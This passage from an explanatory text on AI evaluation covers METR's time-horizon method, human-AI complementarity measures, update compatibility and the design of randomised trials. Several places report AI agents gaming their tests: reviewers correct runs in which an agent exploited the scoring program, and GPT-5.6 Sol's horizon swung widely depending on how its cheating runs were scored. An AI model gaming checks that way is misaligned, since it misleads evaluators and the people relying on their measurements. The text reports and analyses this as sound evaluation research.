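3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program, and correct the scores.
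4. METR fits a curve for the probability of success against task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time. With h for the 50% horizon and β for how steeply success declines,

P(success at length t) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β].

In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum user lists METR's results for two OpenAI models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% figure for a newer Anthropic model, and The Decoder reported the 50% figure in "METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos" (May 2026). The last column shows what the 80% horizon would be if the agent failed at a constant rate per minute of task length.

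| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 5 hours |

Someone who needs an 80% success rate can only give GPT-5 tasks less than a fifth as long as the headline figure. The measured 80% horizons are also shorter than a constant failure rate would imply, probably partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the agent fails some short ones. METR found that among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would therefore solve only about two-thirds of them even with unlimited attempts.

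METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. GPT-5's two horizons imply a β of about 0.81, and extending its curve with that value puts the 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. The data can't confirm that figure, but they do show that a long 50% horizon is not evidence of near-perfect reliability on work of even a few minutes.

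METR reports that the trends at 50% and 80% success rates are very similar and expects the same at higher rates. If so, agents are becoming more reliable on tasks of any fixed length. This is compatible with the Princeton finding because METR measures success, while Rabanser's team tried to exclude the effect of success from its measure.

### Where the time horizon stops working

The precise horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

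Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

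The method is least reliable for the most capable models because METR had few very long tasks. When an agent succeeds at most of the tasks in a test, the point where its curve crosses 50% depends on a few results. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

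OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded that limit in June 2026. METR gave three estimates of the model's 50% horizon, depending on how it scored runs with cheating: 11.3 hours if they count as failures, over 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours under a treatment in between. METR did not consider any of them robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, so the scoring rule affected the result far more than most differences between models do. Counting the runs as failures is reasonable for a buyer, who gets no finished work from a cheated task. But it may understate what the model could do without cheating, which is what someone assessing dangerous capabilities needs to know.

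METR has since extended its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did less well on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. On tasks with checkable answers, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete what takes a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal cites The Information for both figures.

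Data from inside a company look less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work mattered at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

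Naam concludes from such data that charts like METR's badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear or impossible requests. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might need only a tenth as long. A tenth of a 40-hour week is four hours, which is close to the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time. The gap at 80% is harder to explain this way. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

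## Measuring people and AI together

Most of the tests described so far score an AI system's own answers. But when a radiologist consults the X-ray tool, the patient gets the radiologist's diagnosis, which depends on how often the tool is right and on which of its answers she accepts. Two hospitals could measure the same 90% accuracy for the same tool and still have different rates of diagnostic error.

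Suppose the hospital wants its radiologists to see the tool's answer while diagnosing. Until now the tool has only sorted the queue, so this is a new use and needs its own claim and test.

### Three arrangements and two gains

The test compares the reader alone, the tool alone, and the reader with the tool. Two differences matter:

gain over the person = joint result − person alone,

gain over the AI = joint result − AI alone.

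A positive gain over the person is augmentation, and positive gains over both are synergy, which many researchers call complementarity.

In an invented test, a reader and the tool first diagnose the same 100 patients separately.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader right | 78 | 7 | 85 |
| Reader wrong | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The reader then sees the tool's answers. Only two diagnoses are possible, pneumonia or no pneumonia, so she and the tool agree on 81 patients and she has to choose on the other 19. The next table shows two readers who start from these results but choose differently.

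| | Accepts the tool's answer when only the tool is right | Keeps her own when only she is right | Joint result | Gain over the reader | Gain over the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reader | 8 of 12 | 3 of 7 | 89 | +4 | −1 |
| Second reader | 10 of 12 | 6 of 7 | 94 | +9 | +4 |

The tool helps both readers, but only the second achieves synergy. The first would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. (These totals count a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad. A hospital should repeat the calculation separately for ill and healthy patients.)

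If a reader accepts a of the 12 answers that only the tool got right, and keeps k of the 7 that only she got right, then

joint result = 78 + a + k.

She beats her own score of 85 if a + k is more than 7, and the tool's 90 if it is more than 12. Trusting the tool more can't get her past 90 by itself. If, where they disagree, she accepts the same share s of its right and wrong answers, her result is 78 + 12s + 7(1 − s), or 85 + 5s, which is at most 90. To do better, she has to tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. The first reader barely distinguishes them, accepting 67% of the right answers and 57% of the wrong ones when she and the tool disagree. The second accepts 83% of the right answers and 14% of the wrong ones.

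### Shared errors set the ceiling

A reader who always chose correctly would reach 97, because both answers are wrong in the other three cases. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses this case-by-case ceiling as the benchmark and proves that nobody who only chooses between two answers can beat it. This still allows synergy in the usual sense, since the second reader's 94 is below the ceiling but above both 85 and 90.

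The reader and the tool can exceed the ceiling together only by reaching an answer that neither gave alone. With measurements, they can do this by averaging. If the reader measures a 10 mm nodule as 8 mm and the tool measures it as 14 mm, the average is 11 mm, which is closer to the true size than either measurement. Averaging can't help when both give the same wrong diagnosis.

The ceiling depends on how much the reader's errors overlap with the tool's, which can't be worked out from their two accuracies. Suppose another tool is also right in 90 cases, but the reader is wrong in all ten of the cases that the tool gets wrong. The ceiling is then 90, and she can't improve on the tool by choosing between its answers and her own. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on this overlap and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on a range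 of forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

People can also misjudge how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's. If the reader and the tool both react to the same grey patch, the tool's flag adds little evidence, but the reader may treat it as an independent sign of pneumonia. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes this mistake. In this model, when the overlap is substantial, weak AI makes the person worse, and very strong AI does better without the person. Synergy is possible only when the AI's strength is between those two levels, and more overlap narrows that range until it disappears.

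### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right. The first reader overrelies in 4 of the 7 cases where the AI is wrong and underrelies in 4 of the 12 where it is right. The second reader overrelies in 1 of 7 and underrelies in 2 of 12. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses success rates instead. The first reader's are 8/12 for relying on the AI when it is right and 3/7 for relying on herself when it is wrong. The paper counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

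That restriction excludes the three cases where the reader started and ended with the same wrong answer as the tool. Counting them as overreliance raises the first reader's rate from 57% to 70% and the second's from 14% to 40%. But the reader would have given those wrong answers without the tool, so the narrower count is a better measure of its influence. Studies that report an overreliance rate should say which cases they included.

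The share of final answers that match the AI's is easier to collect but much less useful. The first reader ends up agreeing with the tool on 93 patients and the second on 92, although the second makes five more correct diagnoses. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement doesn't show whether people relied on the AI or had reached the same answer themselves.

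Reliance can also depend on cases where the advice makes no difference. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model a person who follows her own judgment when she is confident. When she is unsure, she accepts the AI's answer with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her on the cases she is confident about. Suppose a reader is confident about 70 patients and right about 65 of them, and unsure about 30 and right about 20. Here are two tools she might use:

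- Tool A is right about 27 of the 30 uncertain patients and agrees with her on 90% of the others. The expected joint result is 65 + 0.9 · 27 + 0.1 · 20, or 91.3.
- Tool B is right about 29 of the 30 but agrees with her on only 60% of the others. The expected joint result is 65 + 0.6 · 29 + 0.4 · 20, or 90.4.

Tool B gives better advice where she needs it, but she follows it less often. Amin and colleagues propose using a model trained to agree with the user where she is confident, and switching to a model trained to be right where she is not. The first model would be hard to defend in a hospital, because it would tend to confirm the five diagnoses that this reader is confident about but gets wrong.

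### How a more accurate update can lower joint accuracy

Users learn from experience when they can trust a system, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Suppose all ten of the X-ray tool's errors are among 20 patients with heart failure, whose fluid-filled lungs can look like pneumonia. A reader who has noticed this accepts the tool's answer for the other 80 patients and relies on her own judgment for these 20. She diagnoses 17 of the 20 correctly, which brings the total to the ceiling of 97.

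The company then releases version 3.3, which is right in 94 cases. Only two of its six errors are in patients with heart failure, and the other four are new errors in patients for whom she trusts the tool. If she keeps to her rule, she is right about 76 of those 80 patients and 17 of the 20 with heart failure, or 93 in total. Her accuracy with the tool is then four points lower than before, although the tool itself is four points more accurate.

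Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested this effect in an online game (*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, 2019). Paid workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI assistant that was right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. Workers could also buy a guaranteed correct answer, but its price cancelled the reward. They could make money only by learning when the assistant was wrong, for example about blue squares.

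After 75 objects, the researchers raised the assistant's accuracy to 85% for some workers. Performance improved when the update introduced no new errors. But workers did worse than those who got no update if the assistant now misjudged objects it had previously judged correctly, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

The game isolated this effect by making the correct labels random, so workers could not become experts. A radiologist can look at the image and may notice a new error, which would make the drop smaller. But the workers learned immediately whether they had been right, while a radiologist may find out days later or never.

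Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

Version 3.3 has a compatibility score of 86/90, or 96%, so a high score doesn't guarantee that users will do as well as before. The four new errors did so much damage because they were all in cases the reader had stopped checking. The researchers also retrained simple models on more data to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. Performance always improved, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. The increase from 200 to 5,000 training examples was unusually large, so ordinary updates may be less disruptive.

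A developer can reduce new errors by adding a penalty for them to the training objective. Bansal and colleagues found that this raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy fell more noticeably. The hospital can't retrain the tool, but it can run both versions on the same images, list the cases that only the old version got right, and show them to its radiologists before switching. It shouldn't count on them to notice the change themselves, because users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, according to research cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025).

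### Which comparison answers which decision

The right baseline is whatever the organisation would otherwise do.

| Decision | Comparison |
| --- | --- |
| Give readers the tool, or let them work without it | Joint result with the reader alone |
| Keep a reader checking the tool, or let the tool decide | Joint result with the tool alone |
| Keep the joint arrangement, or replace it with either one | Joint result with both |
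| Buy tool A or tool B for the same readers | Joint result with A and joint result with B |

If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, a hospital cannot use the tool alone. A hospital with readers like the first one still has good reason to use it with them, because 89 is better than 85. Safety can also rule out using the tool alone, because a test on 100 patients probably will not reveal a rare, disastrous error that a doctor might catch. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) notes that researchers studying complementarity generally assume that a person remains accountable for the final decision, and leave out full automation.

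The tool's own result is still worth measuring in that case. If readers with the tool do worse than the tool alone, they are rejecting too many of its good answers, keeping too few of their own good answers, or both, and training might help. A regulator deciding whether to keep requiring a doctor also needs the comparison, because the regulator could allow the tool to be used alone.

### TEAM-DESIGN: choosing which tasks to repeat

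Once an organisation has people and AI working together, it sees only their joint results. To find out what the person or the AI would have done alone, it has to repeat tasks, which takes expert time or computing. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes TEAM-DESIGN, a method for allocating a limited budget for these repeats to decide whether the person and the AI do better together than either would alone.

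The harder of the two comparisons determines how much evidence the organisation needs. By their formula, an 80% chance of establishing both gains at 95% confidence takes about

n = 8.6 · variance of the gain / (gain)²

cases for the harder comparison, if every case has all three results. For the second reader, this comes to about 110 cases for the 9-point gain over herself and about 420 for the 4-point gain over the tool. Her 94 out of 100 would therefore not be enough to establish synergy, even though it beats both baselines in the sample.

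The procedure has four steps:

1. On a small pilot set, the organisation runs all three arrangements on every task. From the results it estimates both gains and builds a model that predicts how the person alone, and the AI alone, would do on a given task.
2. Each new task gets two probabilities, one for a repeat by the person alone and one for a repeat by the AI alone.
3. The organisation draws the repeats at random with those probabilities and records them. A task may get no repeat, one or both.
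4. It keeps the joint arrangement only if the lower 95% confidence limits of both gains are above the required minimum, which may be zero.

For each baseline, the probability of a repeat is

q = √[λ · s / (η · d² · c)],

with a fixed minimum and a maximum of 1. Here s is how badly the model is expected to predict the missing result, c is the cost of the repeat, and d is the estimated distance between the gain and its required minimum. The method sets λ to favour the harder comparison and η to meet the budget. A task that costs four times as much to repeat gets half the probability, all else being equal.

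Tasks that aren't repeated still count towards the result through the model's prediction. Suppose an engineer and a coding agent solved a task together, and the model gives the engineer an 80% chance of solving it alone. The estimated gain over the engineer is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If the probability of a repeat is 20%, each repeat represents five tasks, so the method multiplies the prediction's error by five and adds it to the estimate. If the engineer then fails alone, the estimate becomes 0.2 + 5 · 0.8, or 4.2. A single task can't have a gain that large, but the average over many random draws of whether to repeat the task is 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 4.2, which is the correct gain of 1. A poor model therefore makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

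In 77.1% of simulations where one comparison was clearly harder, TEAM-DESIGN correctly found that the joint arrangement beat both alternatives, compared with 65.1% for a standard method that accounts for only uncertainty and cost. When the comparisons were about equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN did worse than the standard method, at 39.1% against 44.4%. TEAM-DESIGN's rate of false claims stayed below 5% even when the researchers gave it a misleading pilot.

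The evidence from real data is weaker. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed six clinical settings, and assisted clinicians did not beat both unassisted clinicians and the model alone in any of them. In the chest X-ray data, the model's lead was too large for the choice of repeats to matter, so they shifted the average results to make the comparison close. With a fifth of the full budget, TEAM-DESIGN's typical error was about a third smaller than the standard method's, but still as large as the gain it was estimating.

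The hospital could use a simpler version because its software already records the tool's answers, so it only needs to collect diagnoses made without the tool. These should come from a different radiologist, or from the same one after a long gap, because remembering the tool's answer may influence the diagnosis.

### Should synergy be a standard target?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want joint performance to become a standard part of AI evaluation. They argue that benchmarks steer development, and that those pitting AI against people steer it towards replacing workers. Such tests also mostly reward confident answers and neglect skills that matter to a partner, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. They can also miss dangers, because a malicious person may be able to do much more harm with a model's help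 than the model does alone.

Their proposed first benchmark would use real problems from public software projects and compare four conditions: a programmer alone, the AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. It would measure the number of problems solved, the time taken, whether programmers accept and reject the right suggestions, and how well they work unaided before and after the session. A team could do well today while its human member loses the skill to notice the AI's mistakes, and most accuracy tests would not detect this.

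Testing people and AI together is expensive, participants are slow to recruit, and results are harder to reproduce because people vary in skill, including skill at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose three tiers: automated benchmarks for screening, simulated users for quick comparisons, and real participants for systems close to deployment. They concede that simulated users probably understate people's biases and fatigue, and they would keep tests of AI alone, which measure something different. They make a strong case for measuring joint performance before deployment. Their claim that better benchmarks would protect jobs is more speculative, because employers also consider cost when deciding whether to use AI to help workers or replace them.

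Researchers can measure joint performance without making synergy the goal. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (2026) argues that it should be the goal, meaning that people and AI together should aim to beat the better of the two alone. But synergy depends on the baselines as well as on the joint result. Suppose readers get 85 cases right alone, 88 with a tool that gets 80 right alone, and 93 with a tool that gets 95 right alone. Only the first combination achieves synergy, so a hospital that bought for synergy would choose the first tool, even though readers using the second correctly diagnose five more patients.

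Ferrario and colleagues set out further objections before defending a more modest role for synergy:

- It lacks a theory of how people and AI combine their judgments.
- An evaluator can establish it only afterwards, once the correct answers are known, so it can't tell a doctor whether to accept the answer on the screen. It may also disappear after an update.
- It concerns relative accuracy only. A team can beat two poor performers and still be poor, or do better on average while doing worse for one group of patients.
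- It ignores the size of the gain and what the gain costs in time, training and effort.

Their reply comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. They ask when a patient who sees neither the tool nor the doctor's reasoning is justified in accepting a diagnosis that the two reached together. Building on a theory called computational reliabilism, they argue that the patient is justified if the whole process is reliable, meaning it usually gives adequate answers to this kind of question. A record of synergy is evidence of reliability, because it suggests that either party alone would have been less reliable.

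On this account, synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If the tool were always right, a doctor could not improve on it, but the process would still be reliable if the doctor always accepted its answer. Evidence of reliability also includes tests under the intended conditions, results for each group of patients, training in when to overrule the tool, and a procedure for updates. Ferrario and colleagues recommend aiming for "efficient complementarity", in which the gain is worth the user's effort.

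This answers the objection that synergy is too narrow by treating synergy as one piece of evidence among several. It helps less when the pieces conflict, because how much each should count depends on the setting, and the theory doesn't specify it. If the second reader needed twice as long per image to reach 94, the hospital would still have to decide whether the nine extra correct diagnoses were worth the longer wait for everyone else.

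## Running a study with human participants

The hospital has to observe its radiologists using the X-ray tool to learn how well they will diagnose with it, because it can't calculate this from their accuracy and the tool's. Ideally, it would run a randomised controlled trial, choosing at random which participants use the tool or which cases they use it on. Radiologists who volunteer to try a new tool may be better or keener than their colleagues, and if the hospital simply compared users with non-users, it would attribute that difference to the tool.

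*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts methods from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering to such trials. It derives 33 guidelines from five principles. Four are the types of validity in Shadish, Cook and Campbell's scheme (construct, internal, external and statistical conclusion validity), and the fifth is transparency, so that others can check and repeat the work. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better.

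*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds practical experience from interviews with 16 people who had run, or were running, studies of how language models affect human performance. The 16 studies they discussed had from under 20 to almost 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

### Planning the study

The first step is to choose the decision the study should inform, because that decision determines the comparison. If a hospital is deciding whether to give its radiologists an AI tool, the control group should work as radiologists there do now. A control group "without AI" can be hard to define, since ordinary software already contains AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so people working "without AI" are always using some other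 technology. If the radiologists already use software that measures nodules, both groups should keep it.

The guidelines include a sentence template for reporting results, which is also useful for planning. A team that cannot fill in every part except the result has not finished designing the study. For the hospital, the sentence might read: "Among our radiologists reading emergency chest X-rays, access to version 3.2 changed the share of correct diagnoses by X percentage points, compared with current practice, over three months."

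The participants should resemble the intended users in expertise and experience with AI, but budgets often prevent this. One interviewee studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Medical students would be cheaper than radiologists, but they would probably gain more from good advice and notice fewer of the tool's mistakes. For studies with fewer than 500 participants, the guidelines recommend grouping people by skill and AI experience, then randomly assigning them to conditions within each group, so that most of the novices don't end up in the same condition.

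To choose realistic tasks, researchers should first observe and interview users where they work, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). The report also calls for methods of testing people and AI at or beyond the limits of the AI's competence. For the X-ray tool, that means including night shifts, interruptions and patients with heart failure. Every study has to leave some tasks out, so a tool that shows no benefit for pneumonia in a trial might still help with collapsed lungs.

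The researchers then fix the model version for the whole trial. In one cybersecurity study that Paskov and colleagues discuss, a public model began refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches the whole AI group at once, the trial still measures the effect of access to a changing product. If it reaches some participants earlier than others, the group uses two different systems at the same time.

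Under the guidelines, both groups should also use the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group, so that researchers don't mistake a better screen layout for better AI. This is right for testing whether the tool's answers help. But a hospital choosing between buying the whole product and keeping its old screens should compare those two options.

Before collecting data, the team registers its plan publicly and names one primary outcome, because testing many outcomes, like comparing many systems, makes chance differences more likely to look real. Participants will know whether they have the AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try, but the people who score the results don't need to know who had it. The team should disclose any support from the company whose product it is testing. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological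 laboratory* (2025), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, discloses that OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT.

Finally, the researchers record how often people consult the system, how long they take, and what they change afterwards. Without these records, a null result could mean either that the AI's advice was useless or that participants did not read it.

### The 0.005 threshold and its cost

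A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the AI had no effect. Researchers in most fields call a result significant if p is below 0.05. For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines propose a threshold of 0.005.

A significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 would reduce the number of false claims that a young field could accumulate. Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects, of which 100 are real, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real one. They will find 80 real effects. At the 0.05 threshold, they will also report 45 that don't exist, so 36% of their positive results will be false. At 0.005, they will report four or five that don't exist, and about 5% of their positive results will be false.

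The cost is a larger sample. Let d be the effect size, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation between people. For two equal groups,

participants per group = 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² / d².

For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, z₂ is 0.84. The value of z₁ is 1.96 at the 0.05 threshold and 2.81 at 0.005, so the stricter threshold requires about 1.7 times as many people. The guidelines suggest planning for a d of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better estimate, and note that testing whether an effect differs between kinds of users requires about four times as many people.

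| Effect size | Total participants at 0.05 | Total at 0.005 | Total at 0.005 to test for a difference between two kinds of users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 350 | 590 | 2,370 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 330 | 1,330 |

A team that adopts the stricter threshold but keeps the smaller sample has only a 50% chance of detecting a real effect. The median sample size in Paskov and colleagues' interviews was 110 participants. A study of that size with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.53 at the old threshold and 0.70 at the new one. Many existing studies are therefore probably too small to detect effects of the size that researchers should expect according to the guidelines.

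The stricter threshold makes sense for a published claim that others will build on. It seems less suitable for the hospital's purchasing decision, because missing a real improvement also harms patients. The hospital could instead check whether the confidence interval lies above the smallest gain worth paying for. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and very large registered trials. They also recommend treating p-values as degrees of evidence rather than as pass or fail.

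### Separate groups, the same readers, or a field trial

Few hospitals could recruit 330 radiologists, so the choice of design matters.

| Design | Main strength | Typical faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate groups: some people get the AI, others don't | Nobody's work without the AI is affected by having used it | Needs many people; control participants may use AI anyway |
| Same readers: each person works both with and without the AI | Needs far fewer people | Readers remember cases, improve with practice or tire |
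| Field trial: the AI is switched on for some days, wards or hospitals | Measures real work and its consequences | Slow; the model may change; one patient's treatment can affect another's |

When each reader works under both conditions, differences in skill between readers largely cancel out. If ρ is the correlation between a reader's scores in the two conditions, the total number of people needed is multiplied by (1 − ρ)/2. With a correlation of 0.6, the study needs 67 radiologists instead of 330. It could use even fewer if each read many images, but the result would depend heavily on which radiologists took part.

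The order of the conditions can distort the comparison. Suppose the tool adds 4 points and practice during the study adds 3. If everyone reads without the tool first, the tool appears to add 7 points. If half the readers start with the tool instead, it appears to add 1 point for them and 7 for the others, which averages to the correct 4. This works only if practice has the same effect in either order. A reader who has learned from the tool where to look may keep that skill when later reading without it, which would make the tool seem less useful than it is.

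A separate problem is that a radiologist who sees the same unusual image twice may remember it and repeat her first diagnosis. Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving several weeks between sessions. Or they can avoid showing anyone the same image twice by giving each radiologist half the images with the tool and the other half without it, and swapping the halves for other radiologists.

Field trials can measure outcomes that a laboratory study can't, such as how long patients wait for treatment. But if an AI tool sorts the queue of images to be read, the hospital shouldn't randomize individual patients. Reordering the queue doesn't change the average wait if every image takes equally long to read. If half the patients are in the tool's group and their average wait falls by 10 minutes, the other half must wait an average of 10 minutes longer, and the measured difference would be 20 minutes.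 Switching the tool on and off by day avoids most of this distortion, but patients on the same day then form a cluster, so the trial needs more patients.

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considers phased introductions an underused opportunity for research. Companies often can't give everyone a new system at once, so they could work with researchers to compare sites that get it early with sites that get it late, at little extra cost. This comparison is a randomised trial if the company chooses the order by chance, but it has the same weakness as a study of volunteers if the keenest sites go first.

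### Participants who don't use what they were assigned

In a drug trial, the control group usually can't get the drug. In a study of chatbots, anyone with a phone can get a similar product. If assignment affects results only through use of the AI, and the AI helps all users equally, then

observed difference = effect of using AI · (share using it in the AI group − share using it in the control group).

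Suppose using the AI raises scores by 10 points, but only 80% of the AI group use it and 30% of the control group do. The observed difference between the groups is then 5 points, and detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting a 10-point difference.

The guidelines treat the comparison by assigned group as the main result and recommend estimating the effect on people who followed their assignment as an additional check. In the example, that estimate is 5 divided by 0.5, or 10 points. The 5-point difference is the effect of offering the AI when many people already have one, while the 10-point estimate is closer to the effect of using it.

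Researchers can block websites, lend participants restricted laptops or schedule the groups at different times. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and the researchers exclude their data. But excluding these participants can bias the result. If the control participants who struggled most were the ones who turned to AI, removing them makes the control group look better than it should. It is safer to use the admissions to estimate the share of users in the formula above. Paying participants for good results makes the work more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

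### How practice and feedback change the result

A short trial measures people who are new to the system. Treatment groups often use AI less than researchers expect, according to interviewees in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers studies of chemical and biological risks. Some participants don't know that they can upload a photograph of an experiment and ask what went wrong. Training both groups beforehand reduces this problem, but the trial then measures trained users. That is appropriate for a hospital that will train its staff, or for a safety study of how much harm a skilled user could do.

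Researchers must also choose whether to give participants feedback. Radiologists rarely get immediate feedback at work, so a study that gives them the correct diagnosis after every image can show what they could learn about the tool's errors but overstate what they will learn. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, add that one case teaches a participant very little, so researchers who rely on feedback need many cases. They should also report results by stage of the study, because new and experienced users may perform differently. An average accuracy of 90%, for example, could hide a rise from 86% in the first hundred images to 94% in the last hundred.

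Users also change between studies. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that readers confuse how well people use a model now with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A team can't measure the latter by rerunning an old study, as it could with a benchmark, because it has to recruit new people, who will have more experience with AI by then.

### Whether participants know enough to decide well

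Many experiments conclude that people trust AI too much or too little. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a decision faulty only if a perfectly rational participant could have found the better one from the information provided. Let q(θ) be the probability of each possible state θ, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, given everything the participant has been told and shown. Let S(a, θ) be the score for choosing action a when the state is θ. The best decision is the action with the highest value of

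Σ q(θ) · S(a, θ).

Participants in a study of the X-ray tool need to know how common pneumonia is and how the study scores each error. Suppose radiologists are told only that the tool finds 90% of pneumonias and clears 90% of healthy patients and, for simplicity, they see its flag but not the image. As before, a flagged patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia if 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, but only 15.5% if 20 are. If the study counts every error equally, the best response to a flag in the second case is to reject it. The radiologists would then reject 18 correct flags, and researchers who checked their answers against the true diagnoses might call this underreliance. If a missed pneumonia counts as much as nine false alarms, accepting the flag is best in both cases.

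The same argument applies to the usual counts of overreliance. A participant who gets advice that is right nine times in ten, and who can't tell when it is wrong, decides well by accepting it every time. The count still records overreliance in one case out of ten. It correctly measures how often she accepted wrong advice, but it doesn't show that she could have done better.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish four ways participants can fall short of the best decision even when they have enough information. A radiologist might start with the wrong idea of how common pneumonia is, misread the tool's display, draw the wrong conclusion from what she reads, or judge the probability correctly and still choose the wrong action. Each error calls for a different remedy, such as a clearer display for misreadings. Participants can also misunderstand the task.

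Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Another 25 did not, and four reported too little to tell. The studies also often paid participants by one rule and judged them by another. For example, 14 of the 39 paid everyone a flat amount.

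Hullman and colleagues argue that study participants need a scoring rule, even though nobody gives one to a real radiologist. They say that she has her own goals and knowledge at work, whereas participants in a vague experiment each guess what the researchers want, so the researchers learn little about real work from the resulting variation. Their criticism is convincing, but it applies only to claims about faulty decisions. If people with AI were more accurate in a properly randomised trial, the AI caused the improvement, even if nobody explained the scoring. The hospital could therefore use such a trial to decide whether to buy the tool, but not to find out why its radiologists fell short of the best possible result.

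### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried combining tests with and without human participants. In the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, plan meals or plan trips. NIST tested them in three ways:

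- In model testing, NIST sent each application a fixed set of prompts, such as a request for a barbecue recipe that suits someone with a nut allergy.
- In red teaming, people deliberately tried to make it break its rules, for example by getting it to invent a landmark.
- In field testing, people used it for their own purposes and then filled in a questionnaire.

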